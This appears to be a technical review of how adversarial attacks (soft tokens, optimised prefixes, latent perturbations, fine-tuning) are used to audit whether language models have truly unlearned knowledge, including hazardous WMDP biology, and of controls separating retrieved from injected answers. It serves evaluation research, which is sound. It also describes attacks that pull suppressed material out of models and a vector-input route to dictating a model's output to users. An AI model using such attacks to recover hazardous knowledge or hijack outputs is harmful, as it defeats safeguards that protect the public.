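*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests the idea that an attacker should need more soft tokens to force a text out of a model after the model has unlearned it. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 and a Llama 3 chat model on TOFU, used seven methods to make each forget 20 authors, and optimised a separate attack towards each reference answer. If 3,000 steps did not produce the answer, they doubled the number of soft tokens, up to 16.

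| Llama 2 model | Soft tokens needed (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 ± 3.25 |
| Fine-tuned on TOFU | 2.95 ± 3.35 |
| Unlearned, lowest of seven (gradient difference) | 3.06 ± 3.34 |
| Unlearned, highest of seven (trained to refuse) | 3.40 ± 3.20 |

The attack needed about three soft tokens to get the answers from the original model, the same as for the model that had been fine-tuned on the invented authors. The Llama 3 averages are all between 3.11 and 3.33 tokens. But Llama 3 was released after TOFU and may have been trained on it, so Llama 2 is the cleaner test.

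The standard deviations are larger than most of the means, and every attack uses at least one soft token, so most answers must have needed only one or two, while a few needed eight or sixteen. When Chen and colleagues allowed 10,000 steps, one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer. So the average of three seems to depend mainly on how often the optimiser got stuck in its first 3,000 steps.

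Pairwise Welch's t-tests showed no significant difference between the models. The lowest p-value was 0.509, for the refusal-trained model against the fine-tuned one. A high p-value does not show that two models are equally hard to attack, because a test on few or noisy data can miss real differences. Given the means and spreads in the table, a p-value of 0.509 corresponds to only about 47 answers per model, although the forget set has 400. With 47 answers, the refusal-trained model could need anywhere from 0.9 fewer soft tokens than the fine-tuned model to 1.8 more. With 400 answers per model, the same difference of 0.45 soft tokens would have given a p-value of about 0.05.

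The case against answer targets doesn't depend on this test, though. The attack gets the answer from a model that never had it, so getting the same answer from an unlearned model cannot show that the knowledge survived. Examining the optimised soft tokens doesn't help much either. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish soft tokens made for the untouched model from those made for the fine-tuned one. It fitted its training data but could not decisively classify the soft tokens made for the unlearned models.

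Their Harry Potter experiment is less informative. Eldan and Russinovich's edited Llama 2 needed 4.1 to 6.5 soft tokens on average, depending on the prompt format, and an ordinary Llama 3 needed 5.6. Llama 3 was surely trained on text about Harry Potter, so it cannot stand in for a model that never learned the material. Chen and colleagues also found that, in the chat format, the edited model produced all the supposedly forgotten information when they rephrased the prompts by hand. So the edited model had kept the knowledge, even if an answer-target attack is the wrong way to show it.

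### How much text one vector can carry

To find out how much an attack can supply, Chen and colleagues optimised soft tokens towards random strings. They drew each character from 94 printable symbols and gave the model no question, only the soft tokens. One soft token was enough for strings of 150 characters, and ten were enough for 400. (Their introduction gives these figures in tokens, but the experiment counts characters.) Some attempts failed and needed a new random start, though never more than ten for a string. No model can have learned these strings in training, so all the information in them must have come through the soft tokens. For the longest string, that is

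$$400 \times \log_2 94 \approx 2{,}620 \text{ bits}.$$

The corresponding figure for one soft token is about 980 bits. Neither figure is an upper limit, because Chen and colleagues stopped at ten soft tokens for lack of computing time.

A single vector can hold much more. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) froze a model, placed one adjustable vector before a text, and optimised the vector until the model predicted that text. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough for passages of up to 1,568 tokens from published books, and for up to 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. They counted a passage as stored if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens, given the correct preceding text each time. If the model had to continue from its own output, one mistake could lead to others, so these lengths somewhat overstate how much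 text it could generate from the vector alone.

Some of the text would have been predictable without the vector. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured the information gain,

$$C_H = H_{\text{LM}} - H_{\text{LM+mem}},$$

which is the number of bits needed to encode the text using the model's own predictions, minus the number still needed once the vector is in place. For Llama-3.1-8B the gain was about 4,900 bits on the books, 4,500 on random words, and 4,800 on fan fiction published after the model's release. The books were probably in the training data and the fan fiction cannot have been, yet the vector carried about the same amount for both.

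This helps explain why Chen and colleagues found so little difference between models. Suppose a model that was never trained on anything about the invented novelist Teodor Alvenmark gives the sentence "Teodor Alvenmark comes from Bergen" a probability of one in a million. The soft token has to supply about 20 bits. If the model still stores the fact and gives the sentence a probability of one half, the soft token has to supply one bit. The attack needs 19 fewer bits in the second case, but a single vector can carry thousands, so it succeeds easily in both.

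Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, got comparable results from smaller models, of 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. He perturbed the activations of the first few tokens just after the embedding layer, which amounts to changing their embeddings. Perturbing a single token could dictate up to about 100 tokens of output. Across models, controlling one bit of output took 16 to 25 bits of input. Kuratov and colleagues' figure for random words comes to about 14 bits, since a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits.

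### Why a stored string is not an answer key

The answer key to WMDP's 1,273 biology questions is only 2,546 bits long, because each choice among four letters takes two bits. Ten soft tokens made a model recite a string with slightly more information than that, and one vector in Kuratov and colleagues' experiment carried nearly twice as much. Judging by capacity alone, a perturbation might be able to contain the answers to the whole test.

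Reciting a string is much easier than using an answer key, however. The string always comes out in the same order, and each character follows from the soft tokens and the characters before it. To use an answer key, the model would have to identify which of 1,273 questions it had been given and find the matching entry. The frozen weights would have to perform this lookup, although nothing in pretraining taught them to read a table out of an embedding.

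Fort's work gives some idea of how much harder this is. He also optimised single perturbations that had to work in several contexts at once, with a different target in each. His rule for the number of output tokens that an attacker can dictate is

$$t_{\max} = \kappa f\,\frac{a}{n},$$

where $a$ is the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controls, $f$ is the fraction of each activation that the attacker may change, $n$ is the number of contexts, and $\kappa$ is a constant for each model. Contexts share the capacity, so a perturbation that can dictate 100 tokens after one prompt can dictate only one token after each of 100 prompts. If $\kappa$ is 100, dictating one letter for each of 1,273 questions would take the activations of about 13 tokens.

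So a soft prompt may be able to store an answer key, if the rule still holds for that many contexts and for larger models. But the optimiser would need all 1,273 answers to build it. Che and colleagues optimised their universal perturbations on 64 questions. The correct letters for those questions come to 128 bits, which don't include the answer to any other question.

### What a soft prompt can teach a frozen model

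In theory, a single vector can supply the reply to every possible input, if the model is designed to read it. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, built a small transformer that takes one token from the user and replies with one token. They chose its weights by hand so that it looks up the reply in a vector it is given. The vector's first number encodes the reply to the first token in the vocabulary, its second number encodes the reply to the second, and so on. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^V$ ways to assign a reply to every input, and the transformer can carry out any of them if given the right vector.

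They argue that a pretrained model is far less flexible. In a transformer, attention layers move information between positions in the text, and each position takes a weighted average over the others. Suppose the tester puts one soft token $s$ before the question. Let $t_i$ be the attention output at position $i$ without it, and let $a_i$ be the share of attention that position $i$ now gives to $s$. The new output is

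$$t_i' = a_i\,W_V s + (1-a_i)\,t_i,$$

where $W_V$ is one of the model's fixed weight matrices. The soft token thus adds the same vector, $W_V s$, whatever the question is, and only the strength of the addition varies. It also leaves the relative attention among the question's own words unchanged.

Petrov and colleagues illustrated this with a small transformer that had learned to sort numbers in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order, but an optimised prefix could not, even though the prefix was the stronger kind, which sets vectors at every layer. They conclude that soft prompts can bring out or combine skills that a model already has but cannot teach it a task that requires new patterns of attention.

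If this holds for large models, it supports interpreting a successful universal attack as retrieval. But the formula describes only one attention layer. In a deep network, the added vector alters what the next layer receives, so later attention patterns can change. Petrov and colleagues also say that their result does not cover optimised embeddings placed after the input, where Schwinn and colleagues put their soft tokens. Tokens there can attend to the question, so their contribution in later layers can depend on it.

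More importantly, the argument concerns new tasks, and a model does not need a new task to supply a single fact. To make a model output "Bergen", a soft token only has to push the output towards that word, which it can do by adding a constant. The theory is therefore compatible with Chen and colleagues' results on individual answers. It is mainly relevant to whether a soft prompt could give a model a lookup table for many questions.

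Other theoretical work sets similar limits. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that a one-layer transformer with fixed weights cannot memorise certain small datasets, however many soft tokens the user adds. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) extends this to transformers in general and shows that there is a ceiling on how much new information a prompt of any length can teach. Below that ceiling, the number of memorised items grows at most in proportion to the length of the prompt. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a trained network as a Bayesian predictor over its pretraining data, so prompting it amounts to giving it evidence. The paper derives conditions under which no prompt can make the network perform a target task and only changing the weights can.

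Other results point the other way. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, prove that some fairly small pretrained models can approximate any function from sequences to sequences, given a suitable prefix, and they bound how long the prefix must be. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that there is a single transformer that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. These results show what is possible with suitable weights. Whether the weights of Llama or Zephyr are suitable is an empirical question, and the random strings show that real models can do some surprising things with vectors that match no word.

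### Could a text prompt carry the answers too?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, extend the objection to prompts made of real tokens. They use the example of an adversarial prefix that Łucki and colleagues used to raise the RMU model's accuracy on hazardous biology to nearly 55%. The prefix has 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it can hold about 1,500 bits. Feng and colleagues estimate that the correct answers amount to 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or about 1,430 bits. They conclude that the prefix may contain enough information to produce the answers.

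The estimate of 1,430 bits is too high, because a model that guesses gets a quarter of the questions right without any help. The least information that lifts a guesser to accuracy $p$ on four-option questions is

$$R(p) = 2 - H(p) - (1-p)\log_2 3$$

bits per question, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. At 55% this comes to 0.29 bits per question, or about 370 bits for the whole test. So the prefix had about four times as much room as it needed, which makes Feng and colleagues' case on capacity stronger than they claimed.

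But a prefix with room for the answers need not contain them, since any hundred tokens of text have the same capacity. The prefix could contain only as much information about the answers as the optimiser could obtain. By Feng and colleagues' own account, Łucki and colleagues used fewer than ten questions, and the correct letters for those amount to less than 20 bits. The search also used the original model, which can answer the rest of the test, because it rewarded prefixes that made the unlearned model's activations resemble the original's. It compared activations only on the training questions, though, so very little information about the other answers could have reached the prefix this way.

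Feng and colleagues then tried to demonstrate injection directly. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on WMDP's biology questions until it overfitted. They optimised a prefix on this copy using seven of the questions, then gave the prefix to the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, or about 177 more correct answers.

The seven correct letters contain at most 14 bits of information, so most of the gain must have another source. Feng and colleagues attribute it to knowledge that the prefix carried over from the overfitted copy, which is possible because the copy's weights did contain the answers. But the prefix may only have made a small model better at multiple-choice tests, perhaps by reducing a bias towards one letter or by making it choose longer options more often. It may also have brought out biology knowledge that the model already had but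 seldom used. Llama-3-8B gained at most five points when Che and colleagues attacked it before any unlearning, so 14 points would be a large gain from a better prompt, though a better prompt probably helps a one-billion-parameter model more. Optimising a prefix on the original model with the same seven questions would show how much of the gain depends on the overfitted copy.

Even if the copy did pass on some answers, testers of unlearned models don't normally optimise their attacks on a model that has memorised the test. The experiment is a good reason to check which model the gradients come from, but it does not show that Łucki and colleagues' prefix worked the same way.

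### Right letters, wrong sentences

The same kind of prefix scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues took the most probable of the letters A to D as the model's answer, but only 26.3% when they looked at the text of the answer instead. A prefix that supplied letters without any biology would produce this pattern, and they warn that such attacks may overstate what a model knows.

At least two other explanations fit. A model with partial knowledge will do better at choosing a letter than at producing the answer. The search also rewarded the prefix only for correct letters, so the prefix could have damaged the model's ability to write sentences. Since fewer than ten training questions cannot have supplied hundreds of letters, one of these explanations seems more likely than injection.

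The meaning of 26.3% also depends on how Feng and colleagues obtained it. The main text describes checking the model's open-ended answers, while a figure caption refers to choosing the option whose text has the highest probability. If the model was choosing among four options, 26.3% is about what guessing would give. If it wrote its answers without being given options, guessing would score close to zero, and 26.3% would mean that it correctly answered about 335 questions on hazardous biology.

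The format of the answer also affects fine-tuning attacks. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on retain-set data and found that scores on answer letters returned to their original level, while scores on answer texts did not, especially after NPO. Relearning also took fewer examples when they were in the same format as the unlearning data (multiple-choice questions or running text). A tester who knows how the developer unlearned the material therefore has an advantage that can't be seen from the score.

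They found the sharpest disagreement with the adversarial compression ratio, a measure of memorisation. For a text $y$ it is

$$\text{ACR}(y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|},$$

where $x^*$ is the shortest prompt of real tokens that makes the model produce $y$, and the bars denote length in tokens. A ratio well above 1 means that a short prompt produced a long text, so the text can't all have been in the prompt. Feng and colleagues searched for a short suffix for each of 100 biology, 100 chemistry and 100 cybersecurity questions, and counted a success if its length stayed below a threshold. When the model only had to prefer the correct letter to the other three, RMU and NPO reduced the success rate slightly. When the correct letter had to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary, both reduced it a great deal. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU generally lowered the success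 rate, but NPO tended to raise it above the original model's. NPO cannot have taught the model any biology, so this test must also respond to something besides knowledge, perhaps to how readily a model answers in full.

### How much the optimiser knew about the answers

The amount of information an attack can inject depends on its targets. Let $A$ be the answers on which researchers score the attack, $T$ the targets, $Q$ the questions, and $\theta$ the frozen weights. The optimiser computes the soft tokens $s$ from $T$, $Q$ and $\theta$, perhaps with some randomness. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then gives

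$$I(A;\, s \mid Q, \theta) \;\le\; I(A;\, T \mid Q, \theta),$$

where $I$ is the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. In other words, beyond what is already in the questions and the weights, the soft tokens cannot contain more information about the answers than the targets do.

For a neutral target such as "Sure, the answer is", the right-hand side is zero. A soft token of any capacity cannot have brought the name Aragog into the edited Harry Potter model if nothing in the optimisation depended on that name. Chen and colleagues present their attack as a version of Schwinn and colleagues', but they tested only answer targets, a narrower range of attacks than their paper's title covers. Their results therefore do not apply to Schwinn and colleagues' unlearning tests, which used neutral targets.

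A neutral target can still encourage the model to guess, and a cumulative score then counts the lucky guesses. A tester who picks the one correct output out of 100 uses the answer to do so, and this selection can add as much as $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, of information per question.

Scoring a universal attack on held-out questions provides a similar defence, unless the answers share a pattern. Such patterns may be common in benchmarks. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors, and its accuracy on other questions from the same set rose significantly. They take this as evidence of spurious correlations, assuming that each question concerns a different person. But their set has ten questions per author, so part of the gain could come from real knowledge unless they kept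 each author's questions together when they split the data. Either way, if an attack raises accuracy on held-out questions, it can't have done so by copying individual answers, but it could still have learned a pattern.

Feng and colleagues propose that researchers report an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may bring in. Whether an attack stays within the budget depends on what they count. If they count the size of the prompt, any soft token exceeds any sensible budget, because its 4,096 numbers hold 65,536 bits. If they count the information in the targets, a neutral attack brings in nothing, and one optimised on 64 letters brings in at most 128 bits. The second count seems more relevant to injection, since an optimiser cannot fill a vector with answers it was not given.

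### Which results the objection undermines

| Attack | Information about the scored answers available to the optimiser | Could the attack have supplied them? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual attack with an answer target (Chen and colleagues) | The complete answer | Yes |
| Universal attack with answer targets, scored on the same questions | All the answers | Yes, as far as capacity allows |
| Prefix optimised on an overfitted copy (Feng and colleagues) | Seven letters, and weights that had memorised the test | Possibly |
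| Universal attack with 64 correct letters, scored on other questions (Che and colleagues) | Patterns that the questions share | Not individual answers |
| Attack with a neutral target (Schwinn and colleagues) | None | No, but it may encourage guesses |
| Direction removal (Łucki and colleagues) | Averages of the original model's activations on other questions | Very little |

The objection therefore doesn't undermine the main Harry Potter result or most of the WMDP evidence. It does rule out a test in which an auditor optimises soft tokens towards a passage that a developer claims to have deleted, then reports that unlearning failed when the passage appears in the output. It also applies to Sheshadri and colleagues' latent attacks if a tester scores the model on the same forget-set text that served as the target.

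### Attackers who already have the answer

An answer-target attack gives nothing new to someone who already has the whole answer, but Chen and colleagues warn that partial or approximate knowledge might be enough to recover the rest. For example, an attacker might optimise towards the first half of a document and let the model continue. If the second half were correct and too specific to guess, it would have to come from the weights, because the target did not include it. This is a real threat, but it works by retrieving information that is still in the weights, so it requires that the unlearning failed.

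Injection itself can harm people other than the attacker. Fort points out that some systems feed retrieved documents or images into a language model as vectors, without turning them into text first. An attacker who controlled those vectors might be able to choose about a hundred tokens of the model's output to a user who trusted the system. Unlearning doesn't protect against this because the attacker supplies the text.

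An answer-target attack could also produce false evidence in a dispute over deletion. A publisher or a private individual could make a model print the deleted passage and present the output as proof that the developer had kept it. By that test, the untouched Llama 2 in Chen and colleagues' experiment would have appeared to retain every answer, though it had never been trained on text about TOFU's fictional authors.

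## Which controls can tell retrieved knowledge from injected knowledge?

Scoring an attack on held-out questions, a common control, isn't enough to distinguish retrieved knowledge from injected knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models on data filtered to remove text about hazardous biology. They then optimised perturbations of the models' hidden activations on a few questions about the subject. The perturbed models did better on other multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, although they should have had little or no such knowledge to retrieve. To measure how much of a recovered score comes from retrieval, a tester has to run the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge and subtract the result.

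### How an answer can get into a perturbation

An answer can get into a perturbation through the target text, the training questions, a second model used in the loss, or a pattern that the training and test questions share, and each route needs its own control.

A neutral target prevents the target text from supplying the answer. The attacked model can still guess correctly by luck, and giving the unattacked model the same number of tries shows how many lucky guesses to expect.

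An attack optimised to produce correct answers, as Che and colleagues' universal perturbations were on 64 biology questions, could itself supply those answers. Scoring it on other questions rules this out only if no test question repeats a training question. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found that WMDP contains such repeats. For example, two of its cybersecurity questions ask, in slightly different words, what "grunts" are in Covenant, a hacking tool, so an attack optimised on one could supply the answer to the other. Deeb and Roger made a version of the benchmark without close pairs, which kept only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. This figure does not show how common repeats are, because their filter was so strict that most of the discarded questions were not real repeats.

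An attack that uses a second model can also inject answers from that model, as the prefix attack by Łucki and colleagues could have done with the original model. A tester can prevent this by computing everything from the unlearned model alone. This also makes the test more realistic, because an attacker who had the original model could ask it the questions. The attack may be weaker without the original, which makes a low score less informative. Łucki and colleagues note that fine-tuning the unlearned model can produce a substitute, but the substitute could also inject answers if the fine-tuning data contain any of them.

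Shared patterns are the hardest route to close because they help with test questions that the optimiser has never seen.

### What held-out questions miss

When a tester optimises a perturbation towards correct letters, it can make the model more willing to answer with a letter, or more likely to follow a rule of thumb such as choosing the longest option. O'Brien and colleagues found that this rule alone scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. When they showed three other language models the options without the questions, all three chose the correct answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions. Three independent random guessers would all be right on about 20. Some of the 405 may reflect real knowledge, since a well-informed model can sometimes recognise a true statement without the question.

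The longest-option rule might explain earlier results for NPO. Direction removal raised the NPO model's biology score from 29.5% to 45.1%, and an adversarial prefix raised it to 46.0%. A model with no hazardous knowledge could score about as well by always choosing the longest option, so an attack that only restored ordinary test-taking habits might produce a similar rise. The 64.7% that Łucki and colleagues recovered from the RMU model is too high for this rule to explain.

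O'Brien and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to teach their filtered models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers in WMDP's biology forget set with incorrect information and trained models on the results. This often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. False statements should not teach correct facts, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit patterns in the test. TOFU has a similar weakness. Feng and colleagues found that training a model on questions about some of the invented authors improved its answers about others.

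A tester can make patterns less useful by changing the test. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 guessable questions, which left 868. They also prepared 1,076 questions in what they call a cloze format, where the model never sees the options side by side and so can't use the longest-option rule. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, corrects for length, and takes the most probable answer as the model's choice.

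O'Brien and colleagues' latent attack was surprisingly effective on the filtered models in the multiple-choice format but failed in the cloze format. They think the attack may have taught the models general rules for answering multiple-choice questions. Alternatively, the filter may have missed some text, leaving the models with enough knowledge to recognise the right answer beside three wrong ones but not to favour it when the other options weren't shown. In either case, the rise in multiple-choice scores did not depend on the hazardous text that the filter had removed.

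### Testing on independent facts

Deeb and Roger try to remove shared patterns by choosing facts that reveal nothing about each other. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 does not help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. The developer makes the model forget a set of such facts. The attacker receives a random part of the set, $T$, and uses it to try to recover the remaining facts, $V$, from the unlearned model. If the facts are independent, any accuracy on $V$ beyond guessing must come from the weights.

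The design tests a precise definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights of the original model, and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0,$$

which means that the edited weights provide no information about the answer. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, and the original model had learned that, the weights after successful unlearning would not be predictably different. Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to answers that are practically impossible to guess, since a model can infer many others from general knowledge.

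In "Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?", Deeb and Roger used fine-tuning as the attack. They first made Llama-3-8B forget facts written as plain text. The facts came from three collections, which covered the dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions from unrelated subjects, and the reduced version of WMDP. They split each collection into five parts of 157 questions, fine-tuned the model on four parts in multiple-choice format, and tested it on the fifth. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU, and training on incorrect answers, at settings that reduced the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep by at most 5%. In every case, the attacked model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning.

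The facts in these collections came from pretraining, which makes the test realistic but leaves some doubt about whether the facts are independent. Deeb and Roger therefore made another collection by pairing random names with random birth years. They fine-tuned a model on these birthdays, then made it forget them. As a check, they ran the attack on a model that had never seen the birthdays, and that model's highest accuracy was 31.2%.

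If that figure comes from a single part of the collection, it means 49 correct answers out of 157, while guessing would average 39. A guesser would do at least that well about one time in twenty. In their main experiments, Deeb and Roger searched six learning rates and recorded accuracy after each of six passes through the data, so they had 36 chances to find a high score. If they did the same here, luck could easily explain the difference. They take the result as confirmation that the birthdays share little information, which seems right.

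On the birthdays, the attack still recovered much of what RMU had suppressed, but for the other two methods the attacked model reached less than 35% of the original model's accuracy. An earlier version of the experiment accidentally included a few names more than once with different birthdays, and in that version the attack did recover the information. Deeb and Roger noticed the error only after a reviewer asked about duplicate names. A few bad entries can apparently change the conclusion, so a tester should check that the entries are independent.

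### Would the design work with soft prompts?

Deeb and Roger tested only fine-tuning, but the reasoning behind their design applies however the attacker uses $T$. A tester could optimise a universal soft prompt towards the correct answers in $T$ and score it on $V$. If $T$ contains no information about $V$, optimising on $T$ can't put any into the soft prompt.

The main risk is that the soft prompt stores the answers to $T$ without undoing the suppression. The 628 correct letters in $T$ amount to 1,256 bits, and a single vector can store several thousand bits. But storing the answer to one birthday question does not help answer another, so this kind of injection would leave the score on $V$ low. The test would then miss knowledge still in the weights, but it would not produce a false recovery.

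A soft prompt would probably recover less than fine-tuning does, because fine-tuning can change the weights that scramble or block an answer, while a soft prompt leaves them unchanged. A success would be more convincing, though, because a soft prompt cannot add knowledge to the weights.

Che and colleagues came close to this design when they tested their perturbations on held-out questions, but they did not choose those questions to be independent of the training questions. Any attack that trains on correct letters can also exploit WMDP's longest-option pattern. Repeating their attack on Deeb and Roger's reduced WMDP would address the repeated questions but not the patterns, because Deeb and Roger filtered questions by similarity to each other, not by how guessable they were.

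The tester should also optimise a soft prompt on $T$ for a model that has learned neither $T$ nor $V$, and confirm that the model's accuracy on $V$ stays near 25%. Deeb and Roger's result of 31.2% gives some reassurance, since fine-tuning can probably learn most of the patterns that a soft prompt can, but they ran that check only on the birthdays.

### Models that never had the knowledge

Attacking a control model that was never trained on the target knowledge shows how much the attack can gain when there is nothing stored to retrieve. This measurement includes gains from every source other than retrieval, even ones the tester hasn't thought of, provided the control otherwise resembles the unlearned model.

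For TOFU, the simplest control is the base model before fine-tuning, which Chen and colleagues attacked in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. A model fine-tuned only on the retained authors would be a better control for most attacks, because it has also learned TOFU's phrasing and any patterns the authors share.

Hazardous biology is harder because a model learns it throughout pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used another language model to extract key terms from the papers in WMDP's biology forget set, and their strong filter discarded every document containing two or more of these terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase that uses more specialised text. A weaker version passed the flagged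 documents in the final phase to a classifier, which kept about half of them.

They tested the models with four kinds of attack:

- *Few-shot prompting* puts 16 solved questions in front of the test question.
- A universal version of GCG searches for a string of real tokens that helps with many questions.
- The latent attack perturbs activations at layers 0, 8, 16, 24 and 30. O'Brien and colleagues optimised it on 32 questions that they kept out of the test, with no limit on the size of the perturbation.
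- Fine-tuning ran for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology.

None of these is strictly an embedding-space attack, although perturbing layer 0 comes close. The latent attack also changes several later layers, so its results do not show what a soft prompt alone would gain on a filtered model.

Filtered models are imperfect controls. A filter that misses relevant documents leaves too much knowledge in the control, so the tester will underestimate recovery. Removing too much ordinary biology has the opposite effect. Running the attack on both the strongly and the weakly filtered model would show how much the recovery estimate depends on the filtering.

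The models are also weaker than those in most unlearning experiments. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions, only four points above the score from always choosing the longest option. The standard test can therefore barely distinguish knowledge from good guessing, so a tester would have to use the harder versions. The models have also had no instruction training, so a neutral target phrased as a helpful reply might not affect them as it affects a chat model.

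### A measure of recovery

With scores from three models, a tester can estimate what share of the original knowledge an attack brought back. Let $A_u$ be the score of the unlearned model under attack, $A_o$ the score of the original model under the same attack, and $A_n$ the score of the never-exposed control under the same attack. The recovered share is

$$R = \frac{A_u - A_n}{A_o - A_n}.$$

$R$ is 0 if the attack gains no more from the unlearned model than from the control, and 1 if it makes the unlearned model as accurate as the attacked original.

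Take some invented scores: 0.55 for the unlearned model, 0.35 for the control and 0.70 for the original. Then

$$R = \frac{0.55-0.35}{0.70-0.35} = \frac{0.20}{0.35} \approx 0.57.$$

The attack recovered a little over half of the original model's advantage over one that never learned the material. Dividing 0.55 by 0.70 would have given 0.79. Subtracting 0.25 for blind guessing from both scores before dividing, instead of subtracting the control's score, would have given 0.67. Both figures overstate the recovery because they include what the control also gained.

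Deeb and Roger report the simple ratio $A_u/A_o$, which they call the recovery rate, and their birthday results show why the subtraction matters. In a related experiment, their model learned 98% of the birthdays. If the original model in the main experiment did about as well, a recovery rate of 35% means the attacked model scored about 0.34. The model that had never seen the birthdays scored 0.312, so $R$ would be about 0.05, and the attack may have recovered almost none of the knowledge.

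The benchmark by Che and colleagues lacks a control model that was never exposed to the tested knowledge, and estimates of how much knowledge an attack recovered depend heavily on how such a model would score. Their best tampering attack brought the RMU model to 57%, and the best one on the original model reached 71%. If an attacked control would score 25%, the attack on the RMU model recovered about 70% of the knowledge. If the control would learn to choose the longest option and score 46%, the attack recovered about 44%. Both estimates support the claim that a good deal of knowledge survived, but the second supports it much less strongly.

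Estimating $R$ precisely requires a large test. With the invented scores, sampling error puts $R$ between about 0.48 and 0.67 for 1,273 questions, and between about 0.30 and 0.84 for 157. $R$ is also unstable when the original model barely outperforms the control, because the denominator is then close to zero. This is likely with cybersecurity, where the original Zephyr-7B scored only 42.6%.

For a fair comparison, the tester must optimise a new perturbation for each model, with the same number of steps, soft tokens and tries. The calculation also assumes that, apart from retrieval, the attack helps all three models equally. That may not hold if unlearning has damaged the model, which might then be unable to use a rule of thumb that helps the control. In that case, $R$ would be too low.

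The latent attack by O'Brien and colleagues seems to provide an example. They applied representation rerouting, which they call circuit breaking, together with latent adversarial training to their unfiltered model. Under attack, this model scored lower than the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, which makes the numerator of $R$ negative, but higher in the cloze format, which makes it positive. The cloze result suggests that the model probably didn't know less biology than models that never learned any. More likely, circuit breaking also disrupted how it handled multiple-choice questions on the subject.

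Comparing an unlearned model with a filtered control model that has undergone the same unlearning would separate surviving knowledge from unlearning's side effects. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to their filtered models, which made them more resistant to the latent attack.

Some attacks can't distinguish between the models, and $R$ is then undefined, as it should be. With answer targets and enough optimisation, Chen and colleagues got every answer from every model, so all three scores would be 1 and $R$ would be zero divided by zero.

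### Interventions that leave little room for answers

Another way to limit injection is to use an intervention that could hardly contain the answers itself. The best example is direction removal, which Łucki and colleagues used to restore the RMU model's biology score.

The intervention uses one direction for each of 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per direction. That makes about 131,000 numbers, more than six times as many as in five soft tokens. It is still convincing because the researchers computed those numbers by averaging over other questions rather than searching for values that would produce correct answers, so there was no obvious way for the numbers to encode a long list of answers.

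Pruning is a less clear case. The choice of which weights to delete can carry information, even though a weight set to zero holds none. Choosing 0.9% of seven billion weights could encode about 500 million bits. Łucki and colleagues chose the weights partly by importance scores computed from the forget set, which contains hazardous text. These scores probably did not carry answers into the model, but the argument against injection is weaker here than for directions computed from the unlearned model and harmless text.

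Even direction removal would benefit from a never-exposed control, because a single direction could affect test-taking habits as well as access to knowledge. A tester could apply RMU to a filtered model, remove the resulting directions, and measure how far the score rises. If the score stayed near the filtered model's usual level, the recovery in an ordinary RMU model would have to come from knowledge.

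### Should testers have an injection budget?

Feng and colleagues propose an injection budget that would hold all attackers to the same limit. They measure injection by counting the bits available to the attacker and by checking how much training on some data improves answers about supposedly unrelated data. They describe both measures as heuristic and call for better ones.

Counting the bits in the targets helps rule out that the attack supplied each answer individually. This is especially useful for Harry Potter, where there is no matching model that was never exposed to the books.

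Limiting how many bits an attack can inject does very little to stop it from using patterns shared across questions. The instruction to choose the longest option takes only a few bits, and it raises a guesser's score on WMDP's biology questions from 25% to 46%. Getting the same increase by supplying separate answers would take at least 190 bits. An attack could therefore stay well within a strict bit limit and still gain 21 points without retrieving any biology.

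The second measure does catch patterns, and it amounts to running a never-exposed control. The control's gain under attack estimates injection in points of accuracy, so a tester can subtract it from the recovered score. A measurement in bits can't be subtracted directly because it isn't in the same units as the score.

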